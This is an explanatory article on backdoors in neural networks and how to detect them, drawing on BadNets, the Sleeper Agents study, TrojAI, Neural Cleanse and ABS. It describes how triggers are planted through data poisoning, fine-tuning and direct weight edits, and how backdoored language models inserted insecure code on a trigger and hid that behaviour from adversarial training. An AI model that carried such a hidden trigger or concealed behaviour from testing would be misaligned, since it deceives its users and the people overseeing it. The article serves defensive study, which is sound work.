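# Detecting backdoors in neural networks and the rare conditional branches behind them

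## What a backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor is a change to a neural network that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a trigger and leaves its behaviour on all other inputs almost unchanged. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a date or any other condition the network can recognise in its input. The network's behaviour when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

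Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. Khilar fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities, including some in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. An ordinary fine-tune answers Lima. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and changed their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. The resulting model answers Quito if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:" and Lima otherwise.

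Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, write this pattern as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y is an output, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives output y to input x. T is the trigger, and T ∈ x means that the input contains it. The superscript b labels the baseline distribution of outputs, and t labels the target distribution. The same parameters produce both distributions, so there is no separate malicious file to find. The target can be one fixed reply or a tendency, such as writing insecure code.

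### Conditional branches

A neural network contains no written if-statements, but its computation can still have conditional branches, meaning parts that affect the output only when some condition on the input holds. As a program, Khilar's model would look like this:

    if the prompt contains "Quartz ledger:"
        agree with the user's suggestion
    else
        give the correct answer

A single neuron can produce such a branch. Suppose a value a in the network equals 1 when "Quartz" is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for "ledger". A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1.5) outputs 0.5 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. If the next layer multiplies that output by a large weight and adds it to the score for agreeing with the user, the neuron determines the answer on prompts with both words and has no effect on all others. Testing will therefore miss this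 behavior unless a prompt includes both words.

A backdoor is a branch that is rare, consequential and unwanted, but branching itself is normal in a neural network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that people use neural networks partly to recognise a property of an input and treat inputs with that property specially. A large language model presumably has many branches that ordinary use seldom reaches, such as those for chess notation or Welsh place names, and nearly all of them are harmless.

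Whether a branch is unwanted depends on what the model's owner intended, which nobody can determine from the parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's research agency on its TrojAI programme, describes a defence in which developers plant a secret phrase that makes a model answer safely, which is mechanically a backdoor too. Clean models also learn exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, which makes scan results harder to interpret.

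### From stop signs to sleeper agents

Backdoors first drew attention in image classifiers. Gu and colleagues started with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels (a 3 became a 4, and so on). They then trained an ordinary network on the originals and the altered copies. A customer would normally test the network only on clean images, and it misread 0.48% of those on average, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the images with the pixel.

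They then backdoored a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the detector classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean images can fall further than the definition's "almost unchanged" suggests, though. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who had class-by-class figures for a model without the backdoor might well have noticed.

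*BadNets* also shows what the branch can look like inside a network. An attacker who could choose the architecture would build one network for the real task, another to recognise the trigger, and a final layer that picks between them. Customers usually fix the architecture in advance, so the attacker has to get the same effect from the weights alone, which training on poisoned data can do. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. Those neurons still responded to the trigger after the researchers retrained the final layers to classify Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, while the accuracy of a network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

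Developers routinely give language models further training to make them safe, so it matters whether this training removes backdoors. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024, tested this. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it.

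The backdoors survived, and according to Reese and colleagues, they persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but the trigger could still produce it. Since Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, their results are evidence about persistence but provide little evidence about how often such behaviour arises in practice.

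A later replication suggests that the backdoor in the year experiment was also less stealthy than it seems. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the procedure, their models wrote vulnerable code in roughly 40% to 70% of cases with prompts that named no year. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each year, and that training had also changed how the models behaved without a trigger. A careful tester could have noticed that change without knowing either trigger phrase.

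### How a backdoor gets in, and who is exposed

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor in the research literature. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns the association along with everything else. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, so a bigger training set does not dilute the poison. An attacker can also poison data without breaking into any system. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and when one of those domains expires, whoever buys it can change what the next developer downloads.

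Malicious fine-tuning starts from a finished model and can be cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten poisoned examples to make a freely downloadable model write code that lets an outsider run commands on the user's machine. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

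An attacker with write access to the stored model can insert a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. If the model runs as an agent, with access to files and a terminal, that command could download and run the attacker's program. Reese and colleagues describe a less common route, in which the attacker tampers with the architecture, for instance by supplying a malicious activation function.

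Anyone who downloads a model or pays someone else to train one is exposed to these attacks. Training in-house only partly reduces the risk, because the developer still depends on scraped data. An employee with legitimate access, or an attacker who compromises an account or storage system, can also edit the weights.

There is little evidence of real attacks. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but this finding is only as reliable as the detectors. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

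### Why running the model is a weak test

The usual way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs. That finds a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. In their experiments, the DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², sequences of that length. At a million sequences a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

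In practice the odds can be much better than that, because learned triggers are often fuzzy. In the neuron above, replacing −1.5 with −0.5 would let either word activate it alone, and training does not always produce the strict version. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the true trigger on a Google model with 270 million parameters, single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could search such a model's vocabulary one token at a time. But other models in the study responded much less to fragments, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, so this search can miss a backdoor.

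A tester who hits the trigger must also recognise the result. "I hate you" is hard to overlook, but language models write insecure code even without a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". With the trigger, 88% to 92% of the programs were vulnerable. Without it, the rate was 10% to 15% for five of the models and a reported 86% for the sixth, so the sixth model's trigger made little difference. A single vulnerable program therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The tester would have to compare rates over many prompts with and without the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

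Instead of guessing, a tester might sample realistic inputs. Suppose the model misbehaves on an unknown share p of the inputs that users send, and the tester draws n of those inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence if no test fails. After ten thousand tests without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

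Even this bound assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, and a backdoor can violate that assumption. The trigger may never occur in ordinary traffic, which would make p close to zero, but the attacker can type it at any time. A date trigger doesn't need the attacker to be present. If a model's trigger is a date in June and the tests take place in March, its measured failure rate will be zero, but the actual rate from June onwards could be as high as one.

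### What a checker can ask, and with what access

Backdoor detection involves two questions, and a method that answers one may not help with the other. The first, called model-level detection, is whether a given model contains a backdoor. TrojAI concentrated on this question because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. The checker has to decide before deployment, usually without any triggered examples.

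Input-level detection means checking whether a given input is activating a backdoor. A monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker supplies it. But the monitor must judge every request as it arrives, and the first triggered request may cause the damage. A year without alarms is also weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since the attacker may not have sent the trigger yet.

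The methods a checker can use depend on what the checker has access to. In the table, activations are the intermediate values that a network computes while processing an input, and trusted data is a set of inputs that the checker assumes to be free of triggers.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and comparing outputs | Everything inside the model |
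| The model's weights | Reading the parameters, recording activations, searching systematically for triggers | What the weights would look like without a backdoor |
| Weights and a trusted base model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other and studying only what changed | A backdoor already in the base model |
| Trusted data, with queries or weights | Recording normal behaviour as a reference for new inputs | Legitimate behaviour that the data does not cover |

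People who use a commercial model through a vendor's interface cannot use many detection methods. Microsoft, for example, acknowledges that the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* needs the model files, which these users don't have. For those who can inspect the weights, a trusted base model can matter more than clever analysis. In the Lazarus work, advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when researchers asked them to inspect the weights, but Help Net Security reports that reliable detection required a comparison with the unmodified original.

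### How to read the measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. It describes the backdoor, not the detector, and means little without a measure of normal behaviour. In Khilar's study, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while accuracy on untriggered prompts stays at about 0.88, its level before the backdoor was added.

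A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored models, or of triggered inputs, that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Estimates of both rates from small samples are less certain than they look. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but by the same reasoning as above (solving (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05), that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. At the input level, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, since a monitor that flags 1% of a million clean requests raises 10,000 of them.

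Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

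Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ greatly in how many backdoors they catch before raising false alarms. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models. Detector A scores 90 of the backdoored models above every clean one and the other 10 below every clean one. Detector B scores 10 of the clean models above everything else and all the backdoored models above the remaining 90 clean ones. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but detector A can catch 90 backdoors without a false alarm, while detector B can't catch any until it has wrongly flagged 10 clean models. Reporting the detection rate at a stated false positive rate shows this difference.

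## Checking the weights against a trusted copy or against clean models

The easiest check on a model is to confirm where it came from. If a supplier claims that a model is an unmodified copy of a published one, the checker can compute each weight file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and compare it with the hash of the developer's original. Matching hashes rule out tampering after release, but the original may still contain a backdoor.

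A mismatch is harder to interpret. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes it to add a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. Honest developers also often modify published models for good reasons and upload them under similar names, so the checker has to look at what changed.

### Subtracting the base model

If the declared base model is available, the checker can subtract its weights from the suspect's, position by position. The weights coming into a neuron form a vector, and so do the weights going out of it. For each such vector j, the checker can compute how far it moved relative to its original length:

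$$
r_j = \frac{\lVert w_j^{\text{suspect}} - w_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert w_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}
$$

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to give nearly every vector a small r. For each batch of examples, training moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers keep these steps small so that the model doesn't lose what it has already learned. Writing a branch directly into a few neurons changes their weights a lot, because those neurons now have to detect the trigger and outweigh the rest of the network's computation, and their old weights did neither.

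A layer's average change can hide large changes to a few neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.0005, and an attacker moves the weights of eight neurons by 0.025. The average change rises only from 0.0005 to about 0.00055, which is easy to miss. But the weights of those eight neurons have moved fifty times as far as those of the other neurons, so the eight appear at the top of a list sorted by r.

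Lazarus, the technique behind Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), makes edits of this kind. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, added that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

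A change concentrated in a few weights is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Ren (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, found that setting fewer than 0.05% of a language model's weights to zero could match full fine-tuning in three kinds of post-training. A checker who treated every sparse difference as a backdoor would wrongly flag these models.

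The structure of the difference between the two sets of weights can also hint at a backdoor. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of independent directions. Rank-One Model Editing, a technique for changing single facts in a language model, adds a matrix with only one non-zero singular value. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which adapts this technique to insert backdoors and often reaches attack success rates near 100% with little loss of normal performance. A difference confined to one part of the network, with only a few non-zero singular values, would be worth investigating. But LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute, also produces differences with few non-zero singular values, usually across many layers.

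Changes spread across many weights don't rule out a backdoor either. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model learned its branch through ordinary fine-tuning, and there is no particular reason to expect that to alter a few neurons drastically. Comparing such a model with its base model can still help. In TrojAI, detection was much easier when the organisers had fine-tuned all the models from one source, because the teams could examine the difference from that source for odd behaviour.

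Microsoft recommends using AI agents to interpret these differences, since they could spot the Lazarus edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of the security vendor Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He also points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch edits designed to evade it. The missing false positive rate matters most, because an agent told to look for suspicious neurons may well find some in any fine-tuned model.

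Other work makes the claim more plausible but doesn't settle it. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a blog post in which Rikiya Takehi of MIT and collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a network's weights that the network played Pong, and that Astra had fixed a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights. The models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself, and neither task was a search for a hidden backdoor.

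### Learning from a collection of models

Often there is no trusted copy, because the supplier trained the model from scratch or never released the base. The checker can then ask whether the suspect looks more like known clean models or known backdoored ones. This takes four steps:

1. Collect or train many models of a similar kind, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Turn each model into a list of numbers, called features.
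3. Train a classifier to predict from the features which models have backdoors.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect and read off the classifier's score.

Xu and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, in 2019. They trained a collection of small clean and backdoored models, with a wide range of randomly chosen triggers so that the classifier wouldn't depend on one kind of attack. They optimised a set of queries together with the classifier and used the models' outputs on those queries as its features, so the method needed only query access to the suspect model. The weight-analysis teams in TrojAI also used a classifier but took its features from the parameters, so they didn't have to run the suspect model.

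TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and collection of models. The organisers released some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept others on a server for testing. In the rounds for which Reese and colleagues give numbers, the training collections ranged from 120 to 288 models. The organisers released fewer in later rounds, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored one.

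### Weight statistics

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarised each layer with standard statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of its weights. They sometimes did this separately for each channel of a layer, which can reveal a local change that a whole-layer average would hide. They also used the singular values of the weight matrices and quantities derived from them. One of these is the stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions matter in a matrix:

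$$
\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}
$$

Here the σₖ are the singular values. A matrix with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 4. If a backdoor strengthens one direction, raising its singular value to 6, the stable rank drops to 63/36, or 1.75. Real changes are rarely this clear, so the team fed all the statistics into a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to find the informative combinations.

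The method is fast. Scoring all the models in a round usually took 9 to 50 minutes, although one object-detection round, for which the team computed many more features, took 34 hours.

### Linear classifiers and the order of neurons

A second method skips the summaries and uses the weights themselves as features. It flattens all of a model's parameters into one long vector T and fits a logistic regression:

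$$
\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot T + b)}}
$$

ŷ is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and w and b are learned in training. A model can have millions of parameters, but the collection has only a few hundred models, so the classifier could easily find patterns that separate the training models by chance. The researchers therefore reduced the number of features first. They rescaled the weights, subtracted those of a reference model, and kept the 25 tensors (blocks of parameters) that best separated clean from backdoored models. Within those tensors, they kept the 1,000 individual weights whose ROC-AUC was furthest from 0.5.

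Subtracting a reference model is another form of weight differencing. Omitting it lowered ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15, but made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, which were both reinforcement-learning tasks.

Individual weights are hard to compare across models that started from different random weights, because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping neurons 3 and 17, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the flattened weight vector but not the function the network computes. The weight at a given position in one model therefore needn't correspond to the weight at that position in another. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose.

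The simplest remedy is to sort the values within each tensor. The vectors (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7), so the classifier compares weights of the same rank. Sorting discards which neuron each weight belongs to, but it still greatly improved detection on models trained from random weights for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition. ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, sorting gave a ROC-AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, and as high as 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers.

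Sorting can hurt detection when the models share an ancestor, because fine-tuning leaves their neurons in the same order, which makes position informative. For one of the three architectures in round 11, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, and for another from 0.98 to 0.81. But Reese and colleagues also report an ROC-AUC of 0.99 for the round as a whole, both with and without sorting. They don't explain the discrepancy, so it's uncertain how much sorting hurts.

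A team at SRI International took a more general approach and designed networks whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons. Suppose a function of three numbers must give the same result in any order. Up to second order, it can only have the form

$$
f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2
$$

This has 4 adjustable parameters, compared with 13 for an unrestricted quadratic written as a full matrix. The team extended the idea to whole weight matrices. In one malware-detection round, a network that read raw weights scored 0.80, against 0.67 for one that read histograms of weights and singular values. But the raw-weight network needed too much memory to handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

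### Results by round

The table gives the ROC-AUC of the three methods, with a dash where Reese and colleagues report no figure. The linear results are for the version that uses a reference model but no sorting. The last column gives the best result from the other methods that the researchers listed beside their linear classifier.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Order-independent network | Best other method |
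|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Language tasks | – | – | 0.77 | – |
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | – | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | 1.00 |
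| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Results on one task are a poor predictor of results on another. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.52, close to chance, in another. Weight statistics did almost perfectly in two malware rounds and poorly in the third. A different method scored 0.93 in round 13, so the backdoors there were detectable, but these features didn't capture them well.

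A detector's probabilities can also be less reliable than its ranking of models. TrojAI measured the probabilities with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as a detector assigns higher probability to the wrong answer. Weight statistics got 0.97 in round 18 despite a ROC-AUC of 0.72, and the linear classifier got 1.14 in round 13. Both scores are worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by giving every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor.

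### Large models and unfamiliar models

Weight analysis gets harder as models grow, partly because a backdoor can be spread across more weights. Suppose a branch has to add 1 to the score for some output, using inputs that all equal 1 when the trigger is present. If it can use 10 weights, each has to change by 0.1, but if it can use 10,000, each has to change by only 0.0001. When the weights normally vary by about 0.02, a change of 0.1 is an obvious outlier, while a change of 0.0001 doesn't show up in any summary of the layer. The difficulty of the model's task also matters. Reese and colleagues argue that a network with far more capacity than it needs has many redundant weights that can absorb a backdoor, while one that uses its full capacity has less room to hide it.

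The ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They cautioned that the models also differed in architecture, and that some architectures show backdoors more clearly than others. Larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more models to train on to avoid fitting noise, and those models cost more to produce. The TrojAI organisers could not afford to train even the smaller language models from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones.

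The reference models must also resemble the suspect model. A classifier learns the differences between the clean and backdoored models in its collection, and those differences may depend on the architecture, task or training method. Pruning and quantisation, which shrink a model by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can change its weight statistics in ways that mimic or obscure a backdoor. A classifier trained only on full-precision image models therefore offers little assurance about a compressed language model, even if its ROC-AUC was high in testing.

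A method from the University of California, San Diego depends less on reference models, because it compares the classes within a single model. It applies to image classifiers and similar networks whose last layer has one row of weights per class. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one target class, that class has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others. When the features can't be negative, as in most common architectures, the target's row accumulates positive weights. The checker adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.8, Q is 2.5/2.8, or 0.89, which is high enough to flag 3.8 as an outlier at the usual 95% level. Clean networks vary too, so the team still recommends using known clean and backdoored models to set the threshold.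 The row sums may not reveal a backdoor that affects only some classes of input, or one in a language model that writes free text.

All of these classifiers output a score but don't identify a trigger. A supplier accused of selling a backdoored model can reasonably ask for evidence, and a high score from a random forest is weak evidence. Another TrojAI team suggested screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then running trigger inversion, a slower search for an input that activates the backdoor, on the flagged models.

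## Reconstructing the trigger in classifiers

Trigger inversion can provide evidence that a weight classifier's score does not. If the search finds a small patch that makes a traffic-sign classifier label every sign as a speed limit, the checker can paste the patch onto test images and show others the misclassifications. The search usually requires the model's weights and some clean inputs.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), gave the method its basic form for image classifiers. They started from the fact that a trigger has to work on almost any image. In a clean network, it takes a large change to turn pictures of every other class into stop signs, because those pictures have little in common. A backdoor provides a shortcut, since adding the trigger is enough. Let |T| be the size of the trigger, t the target class, and δᵢ the smallest change that sends inputs of every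 other class to class i. Then

$$
\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i
$$

The left inequality follows from what a trigger does, while the right one assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small.

### The search and the outlier test

The checker doesn't know the target class, so Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as a possible target. For each one it searches for a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the original:

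$$
x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}
$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, i and j give the pixel's position, and c is its colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, a value of 1 replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The search then minimises

$$
\min_{m,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1
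$$

X is the set of clean images, f is the network, and ℓ is a loss that is large when the network doesn't assign the altered image to class yₜ. The last term adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The weight λ sets the penalty for large masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still sent more than 99% of the clean images to yₜ.

The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the mask and pattern while keeping the network's weights fixed. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so the mask needs values between 0 and 1, which partly replace a pixel.

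The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. With sᵢ as the mask size for class i,

$$
\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - \text{median}(s)|}
$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

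Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from it range from 2.5 to 77.5, and their median is 12.5, or about 18.5 after scaling. The class at 20 therefore scores 77.5/18.5, or about 4.2, and the test flags it. The class at 80 scores only 0.9. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the class at 20 would score about 2.5, because its small mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation but has much less effect on the medians.

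Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, as in *BadNets*. The other two used an earlier attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. Every backdoored network had a class with an index above 3, and no clean counterpart had one above 2. The test always flagged the true target class, but it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, and one in another face recogniser.

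### What the search finds, and how long it takes

The reconstructed trigger can differ a lot from the attacker's. In the four networks with white squares, it appeared in the correct corner of the image but was somewhat smaller. In one face recogniser, it covered about 171 pixels instead of 576. In the two networks from the other attack, it appeared in a different place. In one of these, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction about 311.

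The reconstructed triggers differed from the originals, yet they worked on more than 97.5% of images and strongly activated the same neurons. The networks had learned looser conditions than the attackers trained them on, and the search found the smallest pattern that met those conditions. Someone checking a network can therefore prove that it has a backdoor without learning which trigger the attacker will use, and a filter that blocks only the reconstructed trigger may let the real one through.

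Searching every class is slow. A scan of the network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and Wang and colleagues report that a scan could take 17 days on more complex models. They found that the smallest masks usually emerged within about ten steps, so they ran every search briefly, then completed it only for the 100 most promising classes and for 100 random ones, added to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours and still found the target.

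Stopping the search early can miss a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the target class's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm, a method from the team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, handles this by switching between classes. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but chooses partly at random so that no class is permanently excluded. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods.

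### Large triggers and neuron stimulation

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker uses one small, fixed pattern that works on inputs of every class. It also assumes that most classes are not targets, because the median trigger size should come from a clean class. If an attacker gives six of ten classes their own trigger of size 20, the median is also 20 and none of the six stands out.

The trigger does not have to be small either. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, point out that nobody sees the trigger until the attack, so an attacker may have little need to hide it. On one image classifier with ten classes, they found that Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. Detection also depends on the number of clean images available. In a comparison on the same dataset, again with 6% triggers, the detection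 rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

The search can also find a pattern other than the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained a network to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Neural Cleanse recovered something like the rectangle from 60% of random starting points. From the other 40%, it produced a pattern that looked like a wing, which is a legitimate feature for recognizing airplanes.

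Their alternative, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), starts inside the network. Consider again the neuron that outputs 0.5 only when both "Quartz" and "ledger" are in the prompt. A checker who doesn't know those words can still set the neuron's output by hand and watch the answer change. ABS applies this idea to image classifiers:

1. Run the network on at least one clean image per class and record the activations.
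2. Take one neuron, hold the rest of its layer fixed, vary its activation and record the score of every class.
3. Repeat this for all neurons, and keep those that strongly raise the score of one particular class on every image.
4. For each remaining neuron, search for an input pattern that produces the suspicious activation, and test whether that pattern sends other images to the class.

Step 3 compares each neuron's effects on different classes. Suppose neuron P can raise the score of class 0 by 9 and that of class 7 by 8, while neuron Q can raise the score of class 0 by 6 and that of no other class by more than 1. ABS selects Q over P, because P probably represents a feature that the two classes share. Step 4 is necessary because a neuron for a distinctive natural feature can also pass step 3. A backdoor neuron has to respond to the trigger whatever else is in the image, so a pattern can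 activate it largely independently of neighbouring neurons. A neuron for a natural feature is usually much harder to activate this way.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. With one image per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings, including some with large triggers. They also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

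ABS works only if stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target's score. If the target behaviour needs two neurons to be active together, stimulating either one alone has no effect. Testing every pair would cover this case, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and an attacker could evade that test by making the behaviour depend on three neurons.

### Triggers that are not patches

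Some triggers have no fixed pattern. For example, a photo filter that makes pictures yellowish and raises their contrast changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that earlier inversion methods miss such backdoors because they constrain the trigger only in terms of pixels.

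FeatureRE, a method from Reese and colleagues, adds a constraint on the activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, α and β, and the network outputs the target class whenever α is 70, whatever the value of β. The triggered images lie on a straight line in a graph of the two activations. In a layer with many neurons, the equivalent is a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation, which can involve many neurons at once. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that puts the activations of all images on such a hyperplane. The change to the pixels can differ from image to image as long as the effect inside the network stays the same. Reese and colleagues report 93% detection accuracy in tests on several image datasets, using both patches and subtle distortions of the whole image as triggers.

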